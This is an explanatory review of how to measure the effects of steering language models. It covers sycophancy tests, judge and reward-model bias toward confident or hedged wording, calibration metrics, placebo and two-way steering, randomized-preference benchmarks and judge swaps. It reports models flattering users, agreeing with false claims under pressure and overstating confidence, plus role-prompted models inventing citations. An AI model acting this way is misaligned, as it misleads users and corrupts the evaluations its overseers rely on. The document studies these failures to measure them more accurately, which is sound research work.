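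The reversed disputes in the table apply the same idea to moral judgements, which have no agreed answer key. A model may reasonably side with either person in a conflict, but it contradicts itself if it tells each of them that they were right and the other was wrong. This check can still miss a biased model that always sides with the same person.

To test whether a model agrees with false claims, researchers can ask questions with known answers and measure accuracy before and after the user pushes back. They also need a test without pressure. In Naveed and Fain's tests, all four personas scored between 53% and 54.4% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test in which no user expresses an opinion. The hard-sycophantic prompt therefore hadn't made the model less knowledgeable, and the model's 8.7% accuracy on TruthfulQA with that prompt was due to the pressure.

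A model that never changed its answer would do well on this test, even though it would ignore valid corrections. So the test should also include cases where the model's first answer is wrong and the user offers the correct one. Similarly, a model that answers no to everything would get a perfect score of 0 on Buchan's measure, so that score has to be read alongside how often the model agrees with correct statements.

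Longer conversations are harder to score with a program. Bhattacharjee and colleagues still use a judge for these, but first establish whether the user's claim is valid. The judge then classifies the response on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and counts agreement as inappropriate only if the claim needed correcting. The judge matched the majority of three human labels on 275 of 299 examples. Establishing the claim's validity first prevents the judge from treating all agreement as flattery, though it doesn't remove every bias.

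Researchers can test a model's praise by changing what the user says about a piece of work. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the baseline model's feedback became more positive in 79.5% of non-tied comparisons when the user claimed to have written the work, and in 45.6% when the user denied writing it. Because the work was the same, its quality can't explain the difference. However, GPT-4o judged which feedback was more positive, and a length bias could affect its judgments if the kinder feedback was also longer. Researchers could avoid this by asking the model to mark the work out of ten and comparing the marks, although this would miss a model that gives the same mark but adds a compliment.

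## Confident tone: assertiveness, hedging and accuracy

"The capital of Australia is definitely Canberra" and "I think it might be Canberra" give the same answer in different tones. The first contains a booster, "definitely", and the second contains two hedges, "I think" and "might". Confident wording is warranted if the answer is likely to be right, but steering can change the wording without changing how likely the answer is to be right.

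Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, show how far a model's stated confidence can diverge from its accuracy. They built activation vectors from cases in which a model stated high or low confidence. They then asked the model how sure it was that it could answer a question, without letting it answer. On a set of mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 64.7% before steering, 99% with the strongest upward steering and 23.1% with the strongest downward steering. These changes can't reflect better or worse performance, because the model wasn't solving the problems. When a model did solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same response, stronger steering made it less accurate.

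### Judges penalise hedges but don't reward boosters

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether hedges and boosters change a judge's verdict. GPT-4o added common hedges or boosters to answers without changing their content, and people checked the results. In the first part of the benchmark, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and one candidate answer, and marks the candidate right or wrong. The table shows the percentage of 844 correct GPT-4 answers that each of five judges accepted.

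| Judge | With boosters | Plain | With hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 90.1 | 95.0 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.4 | 94.8 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.9 | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 92.7 | 73.7 |

Hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of GPT-4's answers by 19 points, while GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, slightly favoured hedged answers. The penalty also depended on which system wrote the answers. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot fell by only 6.6 points when they were hedged.

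The second part has 823 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response to an instruction. GPT-4o chose the correct response 93.3% of the time when both were plain. This fell to 88.3% when only the correct response had a hedge, and to 90.9% when only the correct response had a booster. The loss from boosters is small but consistent, since 2.7% of verdicts changed from right to wrong and only 0.3% changed the other way. All five judges preferred plain wording to boosters, and boosters to hedges.

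These judges therefore didn't simply prefer more confident answers. A vector that removes hedges would probably raise the scores they give, but one that adds "undoubtedly" to plain answers would probably lower them. This breaks the illustrative model's linearity assumption. If the answers start out plain, steering in either direction could lower the score, and half the difference between the two gains would be a poor measure of the judge's bias.

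The penalty for hedging was large enough to reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's responses reduced its win rate to 22.8%.

### Assertiveness as a tie-breaker

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) expected to find the same penalty in other languages. Their benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, has 320 short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each question has a correct and an incorrect answer in every language variety. Both answers come in an assertive version, which states the answer directly, and a hedged version, which adds a phrase such as "I think" or "probably", for a total of 5,120 items. The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, which always saw a reference answer.

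A pilot with 80 items seemed to confirm the penalty for hedging. The judge accepted 95% of the correct assertive answers but only 60% of the correct hedged ones. When the researchers read the errors, they found that some templates were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi, so the judge could have misread the answers. They rewrote the templates, added automatic checks and built the full benchmark.

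The pointwise penalty then disappeared. The judge accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. Out of 1,280 answers of each kind, it rejected two assertive and one hedged. But the number of questions had changed as well as the templates. The pilot used only five questions, and its 60% was 12 out of 20 answers, which could have come from two questions failing in all four language varieties.

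In the pairwise test, the judge had to choose the more correct of two answers or declare a tie. Each row of the table covers 1,280 pairs.

| Pair | Assertive wins | Hedged wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were correct, the judge should have declared a tie, but it nearly always chose the assertive one. It was able to declare ties, and did so for most pairs of incorrect answers. But an assertive wrong answer beat a hedged correct one only twice.

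Some preference for assertive correct answers may be reasonable. *One Bias After Another* proposes that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer highest, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged incorrect one, then a direct incorrect one. By this standard, the clearer mistake is in the second row, where the assertive answer won 116 times and the hedged one 30.

Datta and Baitalik suggest that the assertive answers may have won because they looked more like the short, direct reference answers. They don't claim that the result holds for longer or more subjective answers. Their assertive answers correspond to EMBER's plain ones, as neither contains boosters. On both benchmarks, judges comparing pairs of answers often prefer plain wording to hedged wording, but only EMBER tests whether extra confidence helps.

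### Pointwise or pairwise scoring for tone

These results matter for any study that steers a model's tone. Suppose a vector removes the hedges from a model's answers and changes nothing else. A judge like GPT-4o-mini would give the answers the same accuracy scores as before when rating them one at a time, but the steered answer would win almost every pairwise comparison in which both were correct. Like skew, this win rate doesn't measure how strong the judge's preference is.

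Pairwise wins are therefore poor evidence that a more confident model gives better answers. Checking each answer against a reference is safer, but pointwise scoring doesn't always prevent bias against hedging. In the first part of EMBER, which was also pointwise, GPT-4o rejected many hedged correct answers. PolyJudge-Uncertain asked only for a verdict of right or wrong on easy questions. A judge that rates quality from 1 to 10 could take off a point for hedging without calling a correct answer wrong.

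### Reward models

Reward models show a similar pattern. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with boosters 0.82 and statements with hedges −1.86. The researchers also found that, in human preference data of the kind used to train reward models, people tended to reject responses with hedges but didn't favour responses with boosters.

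*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical responses. Reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the versions with higher confidence scores, even for responses that people had rejected. Steering a model to report "confidence: 9" could therefore raise its reward, even though adding "undoubtedly" would lower it.

More recent reward models still penalise hedging. *One Bias After Another* tested how often five of them chose a correct answer over an incorrect one. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 27.1 points for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which did well in the tests of added assertiveness by Zhou and colleagues. Apparently, a judge that isn't swayed by confident wording in a bad answer may still penalise a good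 answer for hesitant wording.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces this penalty to the human raters behind the training data. It also notes that models may write more when uncertain, because they qualify and elaborate. Steering toward a confident tone could therefore shorten the answers, and a judge that marks down padding would score them higher for their length rather than their tone.

### When people mistake assertiveness for accuracy

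In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used system prompts to steer the tone of five models. One prompt asked for authoritative, persuasive responses and another for cautious, uncertain ones. Crowd workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers marked as having a factual error, excluding refusals.

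| System prompt | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No tone instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers' own checks show no reduction in the error rate from assertive steering, although the crowd workers' judgments alone would have suggested that it halved. The checks don't clearly show that the answers got worse either, since the percentages imply only about 50 to 60 answers per prompt.

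The cautious prompt may not have made the models more accurate. It tended to produce shorter answers, which contain fewer claims that could be wrong, and it raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. If the models refused the harder questions, the remaining answers would have fewer errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) avoids this problem by rewording existing explanations in a hedged, neutral or confident tone, chosen at random regardless of whether the explanation contains an error.

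Tone hardly affected human raters in the EMBER study. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain answers and answers with boosters, and 87.0% for answers with hedges. But they had a reference answer, whereas Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers had to look up the facts. People may rely on tone mainly when checking the answer takes effort, so a study that validates its judge with raters who have reference answers could miss the bias of ordinary users.

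*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that hedges can help users if they appear in the right places. When the researchers hedged only the AI's wrong contributions, people accepted 34% of them, compared with 59% without hedges, and acceptance of the correct contributions barely changed. In another condition, the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, and 69% of them fell on errors. Acceptance of the correct contributions hedged by mistake dropped from 87% to 49%, although the differences in this condition weren't statistically significant overall.

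Hedges that help users can also lower their trust in the answer. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people used a language model's answers to search questions. First-person hedges made people's own answers more accurate but reduced their confidence in the model's answer and their willingness to act on it. If a study used trust as its preference score, these hedges would count as a failure.

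### Counting hedges and boosters

Researchers can measure tone without a judge by counting words. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did this for models' explanations of their verdicts on personal disputes:

$$\text{net stance} = \frac{\text{boosters} - \text{hedges}}{\text{words}} \times 100$$

Their boosters include "clearly", "obviously" and "definitely", and their hedges include "seems", "might", "perhaps" and "probably". A 200-word explanation with one booster and five hedges scores −2. They left out explanations shorter than 20 words because a single word in them would change the score too much.

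A program that only looks for words such as "clearly" would count "not clearly wrong" as confident. The researchers therefore ignore a match if any of the three words before it is "not", "never" or another negation. This rule catches most simple cases but misses "I don't think this is clearly wrong", where the negation is four words back.

The word list has to suit the subject. The researchers considered counting "reasonable" and "understandable" as hedges, but they read 200 examples of such words and found none that expressed uncertainty. "Your reaction is reasonable" is a firm moral judgement. The list also misses some longer phrases. The hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" lowered reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points, but it would score 0 because it contains none of the listed words.

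A classifier can recognise more varied wording, but it also makes mistakes. The classifiers in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) matched human labels of expressed certainty about 78% of the time, and individual people did only slightly better. A language model can also rate assertiveness from 0 to 1, as in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). That study compared the ratings with human ones, but the method still relies on a model as judge, which counting was supposed to avoid.

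None of these measures shows whether the tone is justified. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), an automatic measure of assertiveness correlated at 0.55 with people's impressions but at only 0.064 with the model's internal certainty.

A model could still use hedges consistently, even if people would interpret them differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many did not contradict it. They averaged these estimates for each hedge. For GPT-5, the averages computed on one dataset were off by 0.11 on new questions from that dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same "probably" can therefore stand for different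 levels of confidence in different tasks.

### Comparing stated confidence with accuracy

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. To measure this, researchers ask for a confidence rating with each answer and check the answers against a key. The expected calibration error sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

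$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N} \left|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g\right|$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of answers in group *g* and *N* is the total. The Brier score instead averages the squared error of each individual rating, where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

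Lower is better for both. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) used them to evaluate steering against overconfidence. Both improved with stronger steering, but in most settings they levelled off or got worse beyond a moderate strength. A trait score for cautious tone might have kept rising past that point.

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 questions before and after steering it toward a confident tone. The model gets the same 70 right both times. Before steering, it hedges and reports 70% confidence in every answer. Afterwards, it states every answer plainly and reports 95% confidence.

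| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Net stance | −3 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average stated confidence | 70% | 95% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Before steering, the model has a calibration error of 0, but it is 70% sure of everything, so its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score of 0.21 partly reflects this. After steering, the model is just as accurate but overstates its accuracy by 25 points.

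Suppose the researcher also has a judge compare the answers in pairs, and the judge behaves as GPT-4o-mini did on PolyJudge-Uncertain. The steered answers would win nearly all of the 70 pairs where both answers are correct and tie in most of the other 30. If a tie counts as half a win, the steered model's win rate would be about 86%.

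## Experimental designs that separate steering from judge bias

Researchers can't count on finding an unbiased judge, but they can design experiments so that the bias cancels out or becomes visible. In the simplest design, two-way steering, they steer toward more of the trait and toward less of it, and report both results. In the illustrative model, a judge that favours the trait inflates the first gain and shrinks the second by the same amount. Researchers can also test fake steering, assign preferences to users at random, change the judge, or compare only answers of similar length.

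### Steering in both directions

Researchers can measure the effect of steering in both directions without a judge if the model chooses between fixed answers. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used 40 sets of two-choice questions in which one answer showed the target trait. They added each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded how strongly the model favoured that answer. They measured steerability as the slope of a line fitted to these results. For several traits, the vector moved the model the wrong way on nearly half of the questions, and an average would hide this.

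Because one line covers both directions, its slope can't show whether steering works better in one of them. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, measured each direction separately. They asked models to choose between saving two groups of people, for example five young people or six old ones. The prompt contained a short cue in favour of one group, the same cue in favour of the other, or no cue. One cue said that the user would prefer to save the favoured group.

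Their measure compares the odds of a choice with and without the cue:

$$s(d) = \ln\frac{f_d(d)}{1 - f_d(d)} - \ln\frac{f_0(d)}{1 - f_0(d)}$$

Here $f_0(d)$ is how often the model chooses option *d* without a cue, and $f_d(d)$ is how often it does so with a cue toward *d*. A negative value means that the cue backfired. The asymmetry between two options is the difference between their steerabilities:

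$$\text{Asym}(A, B) = s(B) - s(A)$$

In the paper's worked example, a model without a cue saves the young 60% of the time and the old 40%. A cue toward the young raises their share to 80%, while a cue toward the old raises theirs only to 45%:

$$s(\text{young}) = \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} - \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.98$$

$$s(\text{old}) = \ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} - \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} \approx 0.20$$

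The asymmetry is 0.20 − 0.98 = −0.78, so this model is much easier to steer toward the young. Log-odds partly correct for the limited room for change near the ends of the scale. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 90% to 93% are both increases of about 0.4 in log-odds.

A model with no initial preference can still respond unevenly to opposing cues. Among conditions in which a model showed no detectable preference without a cue, Blandfort and colleagues found that the two cues had significantly different effects in 44.4% of those involving life-saving choices and 39.3% of those from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one hospital scenario without a cue, GPT-5.2 chose patients who arrived by private ambulance 53% of the time and patients who arrived on foot 47%. A cue in favour of the ambulance patients cut their share to 12%, while the matching cue for those on foot raised theirs to 81%.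 Testing only one cue would have shown either a clear success or a clear failure, depending on the cue.

The models answered only "A" or "B" and no judge scored the answers, so the asymmetry came from the models. When a judge scores steered text, the asymmetry could come from the model or the judge. A measure that doesn't involve the judge, such as a word count, can show which, as it can when a model is near its ceiling.

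The limits of a judge's scale complicate comparisons between steering in opposite directions. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steered a model to write more like a human user or more like an AI assistant, and a judge rated how much it resembled a user from 1 to 5. The unsteered model scored 1.53. The strongest steering toward the user raised this to 3.42, while equally strong steering toward the assistant lowered it to 1.05. The increase was about four times as large as the decrease, but the score could fall by at most 0.53 points before reaching the scale's minimum.

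*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by dividing each change in score by the largest change possible in that direction. It scores a model's choices in moral dilemmas from 0, where the model always favours one value, to 1, where it always favours a competing value. For a model that starts at 0.2, moving to 0.1 and moving to 0.6 count as equal because each covers half of the available distance. By this measure, the role vector covered 54% of the distance upward and 91% downward, so the downward steering now looks stronger. A study should therefore report the raw scores alongside any summary of them.

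A model's initial preference doesn't reliably predict the asymmetry between steering directions either. Lee and colleagues found that a strong preference for one value tended to make a model harder to steer toward the other, though the correlation was only −0.243. Blandfort and colleagues found the same tendency in the life-saving choices and the opposite on BBQ. The two studies' results aren't directly comparable because they use different scales, but researchers need to measure steering in both directions.

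Judges can also react more strongly to a cue in one direction than in the other. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested judges with irrelevant cues, such as appeals to authority. On average, cues meant to raise the score had a negligible effect, while cues meant to lower it had a substantial one. If a judge reacts this unevenly to a trait, averaging the two steering directions won't remove its bias. Suppose the true gain from matching the target is 0.5 in each direction, and the judge ignores extra length but takes off 0.3 for lost length. The measured gains are then 0.5 for steering longer and 0.2 for steering shorter, and their average of 0.35 understates the true gain.

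### Placebo steering

Two-way steering also can't remove an improvement that occurs in both directions, such as more careful writing whenever the prompt contains a user profile. Placebo steering measures this shared gain by imitating the real intervention without giving the model any information about the target.

Spohn and colleagues tested a placebo while developing their benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping. On 100 prompts, they told Qwen3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about any user. For comparison, they ran the same model with no system prompt and with an instruction to be warm, and they ran the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B with no system prompt.

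The judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated every response from 1 to 10 for quality and for personalization. It rated personalization three times: with no description of a user, with a randomly chosen list of attributes, and with a description of a fictional person.

| Model and instruction | Quality | Personalization, no user | Personalization, attributes | Personalization, fictional person | Sign-balanced score |
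|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, none | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 | 5.52 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, placebo | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 | 5.42 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, warmth | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 | 5.48 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, none | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 | 5.40 |

The placebo raised the personalization score from 1.90 to 8.89 when the judge had no description of a user. Giving the judge a description of a fictional person reduced this effect, but the placebo still more than doubled the score, from 0.81 to 1.78. (Averages below 1 suggest that the judge sometimes gave a 0, although the scale started at 1.) A real personalization method that scored 1.80 on this test would look very effective compared with the ordinary model but no better than the placebo.

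The judge apparently gave higher scores to text that sounded as if it were written for someone in particular. General quality can't explain this result, because the placebo lowered the quality score. But quality may matter elsewhere, since the smaller model got lower personalization scores than the larger one even though neither had any information about the user.

The size of a placebo effect probably depends on the judge. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* reports that judges often reward phrases such as "given your interest in machine learning", even when the rest of the answer is generic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only judge that significantly penalised such phrases. It also used them least in its own answers, and across the judges, using these phrases was strongly correlated with rewarding them. A researcher who tested a placebo only with Claude might wrongly conclude that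 its effect was negligible.

### Placebos for activation vectors

For activation steering, the usual placebo is a vector in a random direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared real vectors with three placebos. The first had the same length as the real vector. The second was built from the same examples by the same procedure, but with shuffled labels, so it no longer separated responses with the trait from responses without it. The third changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by about as much as the real vector did. The real vectors had an average effect of 0.124 in the intended direction, while all three placebos had effects near zero.

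Random-vector placebos show that the effect depends on the direction of steering, but they don't remove the judge's bias toward the trait. A verbosity vector makes answers longer and a random vector usually doesn't, so a judge that favours longer answers will still prefer those from the verbosity vector. To test whether the judge is responding to length or to how well an answer fits the user, a researcher needs a placebo that makes answers equally long without using any information about the user.

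A random vector isn't always neutral. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories toward and away from a category labelled "social". At one strength, a random vector alone lowered the category's measured share by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with this random vector, steering toward the category changed the share by +23.7 points and steering away changed it by −17.8. Compared with no steering, the effects work out to about +17.1 and −24.4. The baseline therefore determines which direction looks stronger, so a study that uses a single random vector should report both comparisons.

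A steering vector can also outperform random vectors without controlling the trait in general. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answer encoding and about zero when it was reversed. Tan and colleagues had earlier found that how well steering worked in their multiple-choice tests often depended on whether the answer with the trait was labelled A or B, even though they had balanced the labels when building the vectors.

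### Giving users random preferences

Arbitrary Preference Mapping goes further than a placebo by randomizing users' preferences, so that a model that ignores the user scores zero on average.

Each simulated user has one or more attributes that show in their writing, such as verbosity, anxiety or enthusiasm. Responses vary along ten principles, including how elaborate, casual or gentle they are and whether they acknowledge uncertainty. A random table, *C*, links users' attributes to their preferences on these principles, so enthusiastic users might like persuasive answers in one run and dislike them in another. The model therefore can't rely on stereotypes. It has to learn the links from feedback and recognise the user's attributes from their past prompts.

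In symbols, $a_u$ lists the user's attributes. An entry is +1 if the user has the attribute, −1 if they have its opposite, and 0 if it doesn't apply. The user's preferences are $p_u$, and the judge's score $J_j(y)$ measures how strongly response *y* shows principle *j*. The reward adds up the scores, weighted by the preferences:

$$p_u = C a_u, \qquad r = \sum_j p_{u,j}\, J_j(y)$$

The judge rates only a trait of the response, such as how elaborate it is, without seeing the user. The formula then counts that rating for or against the response.

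Spohn and colleagues' first theorem is about models that don't use the user's history. If every entry of *C* averages zero across random draws, and *C* is independent of the user's attributes, the prompt and the response, such a model's expected reward is zero, whatever the judge's biases.

The proof is short. Let $y_0$ be the model's response. Substituting the preferences into the reward gives

$$r = \sum_{j,i} C_{ji}\, a_{u,i}\, J_j(y_0)$$

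The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each term can be treated on its own. Because *C* is independent of everything else in the term, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_{j,i} \mathbb{E}[C_{ji}] \cdot \mathbb{E}[a_{u,i}\, J_j(y_0)]$$

The first factor is zero in every term, so the sum is zero regardless of the judge's bias, which appears only in the second factor.

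Suppose a judge gives a response 8 for being elaborate when it deserves 5. The reward is +8 in the half of the draws where the user likes elaborate answers, and −8 in the half where the user dislikes them. The average is zero, as it would be with an unbiased judge, whose rewards would be +5 and −5.

The sign-balanced score in the placebo test uses the same idea. For each prompt and principle, the researchers kept the judge's score half the time and otherwise subtracted it from 11. Since the scale runs from 1 to 10, a model that ignores the user should average 5.5. All four versions, including the placebo, scored between 5.40 and 5.52. This confirms that the method removes the credit for seeming personal, but it doesn't show how good the judge is, because a judge that scored at random would also average 5.5.

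### When the win rate is 50%

Many studies report how often one response beats another. This win rate can differ from 50% even when the average reward is zero. Suppose a user's preference for elaborate answers is +3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. The preference averages zero, but the more elaborate of two answers would win only 25% of the time.

Spohn and colleagues' second theorem therefore needs a stronger condition. For any given user attributes, each set of preferences must be as likely as the same set with every sign reversed. If neither response depends on the user's history, reversing the signs turns each win into a loss of the same size. Wins and losses are then equally likely, so the win rate is exactly 50% if a tie counts as half a win.

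The researchers also needed a judge that could distinguish a principle from its opposite. They asked candidate judges to score, from 1 to 10, how far a response followed a principle and, separately, how far it avoided that principle. The two scores should add up to about 11. A judge that gives 8 for "casual" and 7 for "avoids being casual" is probably rewarding something other than casualness. They also checked that one score fell when the other rose, because a judge that always answered 5 and 6 would pass the first test. They chose gpt-oss-120b, which did well on both tests and was faster than the other good candidates.

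This check finds judges that give high scores to everything, but it can miss a bias toward one principle. If the correct scores for "elaborate" and its opposite are 6 and 5, a judge that scores them 8 and 3 still gives the correct total of 11.

### How well personalization methods did

The table shows each method's ratio of wins to losses against non-personalized responses, excluding ties and averaged over ten random mappings. Each user had one attribute, and the methods could use two of the user's earlier prompts.

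| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Retrieval with example responses | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Retrieval with summaries | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Routing oracle | 1.64 | 2.88 |

The retrieval methods look for similar users and show the model what those users liked. Routing uses a small classifier to predict the user's strongest preference, such as "avoid being persuasive", and adds it to the prompt as an instruction. The oracle uses the true preference instead of a prediction.

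Without personalization, the win-to-loss ratios were close to 1, as the theory predicts. Routing with Qwen had a ratio of 1.79, winning about 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The oracle had a ratio of 2.88, winning about 74%. Much of the difficulty is therefore working out what the user wants. With four earlier prompts instead of two, the routing ratio rose to 2.21. The oracle still lost about a quarter of those comparisons, partly because some questions leave little room for style and the ordinary answer sometimes suits the user by chance.

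These figures are good evidence that routing adapts to users, but they don't give an unbiased estimate of how well. The theorem covers only models that ignore the user. An adaptive model's responses depend on *C*, so the proof doesn't apply to it. A fixed bonus for elaborate answers would still cancel, because it counts for the model as often as against it. But if a judge exaggerates differences, scoring a true change of 2 points as 3, the measured effect will be 50% too large in both directions. The classifier was also trained on scores from gpt-oss-120b, which judged the final responses too. Routing may therefore have partly learned what this judge scores as "persuasive" or "gentle", and people might score the same responses differently.

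The bias also doesn't cancel within a single draw of *C*. The user's style appears in the current prompt as well as in the earlier ones, so an ordinary model may give verbose users longer answers without having learned anything about their preferences. The model will then seem to personalize if *C* assigns verbose users a preference for elaborate answers, and to do the reverse if *C* assigns them the opposite preference. In theory, the bias averages to zero only over many draws. The study used ten, and the standard deviation of the routing ratio across them was 0.19.

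Random preferences are also unrealistic. People who write long prompts may well like long answers, but the benchmark doesn't reward a model for using that pattern. The users' prompts were artificial too, because a language model rewrote existing prompts in different styles. The benchmark therefore measures only whether a method can learn an arbitrary preference, not whether real users would be happier.

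### Changing the judge

Judge swaps are easier to add to an existing study, because they only require scoring the same responses again with a different judge. The steering studies that have tried this often report reassuring results. In *MetaSteer*, three judges from different companies gave somewhat different scores but largely agreed on which steering methods were best. Overall agreement was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), the main method scored +15.25% with a DeepSeek model as judge and +15.42% with GPT-4o, even though the judges agreed less on individual responses.

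But such agreement means less if the judges share a bias. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare pairs of Chatbot Arena responses that people had already voted on. When two inexpensive judges from different companies agreed on which system was better, their conclusion matched the human one 10 percentage points more often than a single judge's did. But this gain came from filtering out the errors of one poor judge. The judges also disagreed with the human vote on the same pairs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Because each pair had only one vote, Han and Kim couldn't tell whether the judges shared a bias or the voter had made an unusual choice.

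In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how a swap can change the conclusions of a steering study. They collected real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, such as "data scientist", and made a copy of each without the role. Eight models answered both versions, and a judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 using a checklist written without knowledge of the role.

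The main judge, Qwen3.5-397B, was also one of the eight models, so it might have favoured its own answers. Three other judges therefore scored 200 pairs of its answers with the same checklists. The table shows how much the role changed each score.

| Quality | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, usable output | +0.49 | +0.63 | +0.60 | +0.52 |
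| Expert depth | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.05 |
| Avoiding unsupported specifics | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| Correctness | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Consistency across turns | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.40 |

All four judges rated output produced with roles as more complete and usable, with more expert depth and more unsupported details such as invented citations, although Claude's figure for expert depth was close to zero. The effects on correctness and consistency changed sign between judges, so the researchers treat them as specific to the main judge.

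The sample of 200 pairs may not be representative. With the main judge, the effect for expert depth was only +0.35 in this sample, compared with +0.96 for the same model on the full benchmark. The change in unsupported details was also small. For this model, the main judge's result on the full benchmark wasn't statistically significant.

The finding that roles make models worse at following explicit instructions is more secure, because it doesn't rely on a judge. A program checked requirements such as a word limit or a ban on commas. All eight models met them 17 to 30 percentage points less often when they had a role. In one example, a user asked for a search pattern and prohibited commas. Without a role, the model gave only the pattern. As an "analyst", it added a professional explanation that contained four commas.

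Swapping judges would be more informative if researchers first measured each judge's bias with rewritten pairs and then chose judges with different biases. For verbosity, they could use one judge that favours added length and one that penalises it, as several judges from 2026 seem to. If both rate longer answers as better suited to a user, a shared preference for length can't be the reason.

### Comparing answers of similar length

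Judges from different companies may all reward length, so Ji and colleagues also compared answers of similar length, keeping only pairs in which the answer with a role was 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the answer without one. These figures are for the four Qwen models, whose answers lengthened the most with a role.

| Quality | All pairs | Similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, usable output | +0.687 | +0.225 |
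| Expert depth | +0.965 | +0.459 |
| Correctness | +0.373 | +0.305 |
| Consistency across turns | +0.333 | +0.329 |
| Avoiding unsupported specifics | −0.06 | +0.05 |

The effect on complete, usable output varied least across judges, but it fell by about two thirds among answers of similar length. The effect on consistency across turns barely changed among those answers, although it had failed the judge swap. Swapping judges and comparing answers of similar length detect different problems, so an effect can pass one check and fail the other.

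The increase in unsupported details disappeared in the length-matched pairs. Roles can still cause harm by making answers longer, which leaves more room for invented details. Matching on length excludes this part of the effect, but users still experience it. Regression adjustment for length, a statistical alternative to discarding pairs, has the same problem.

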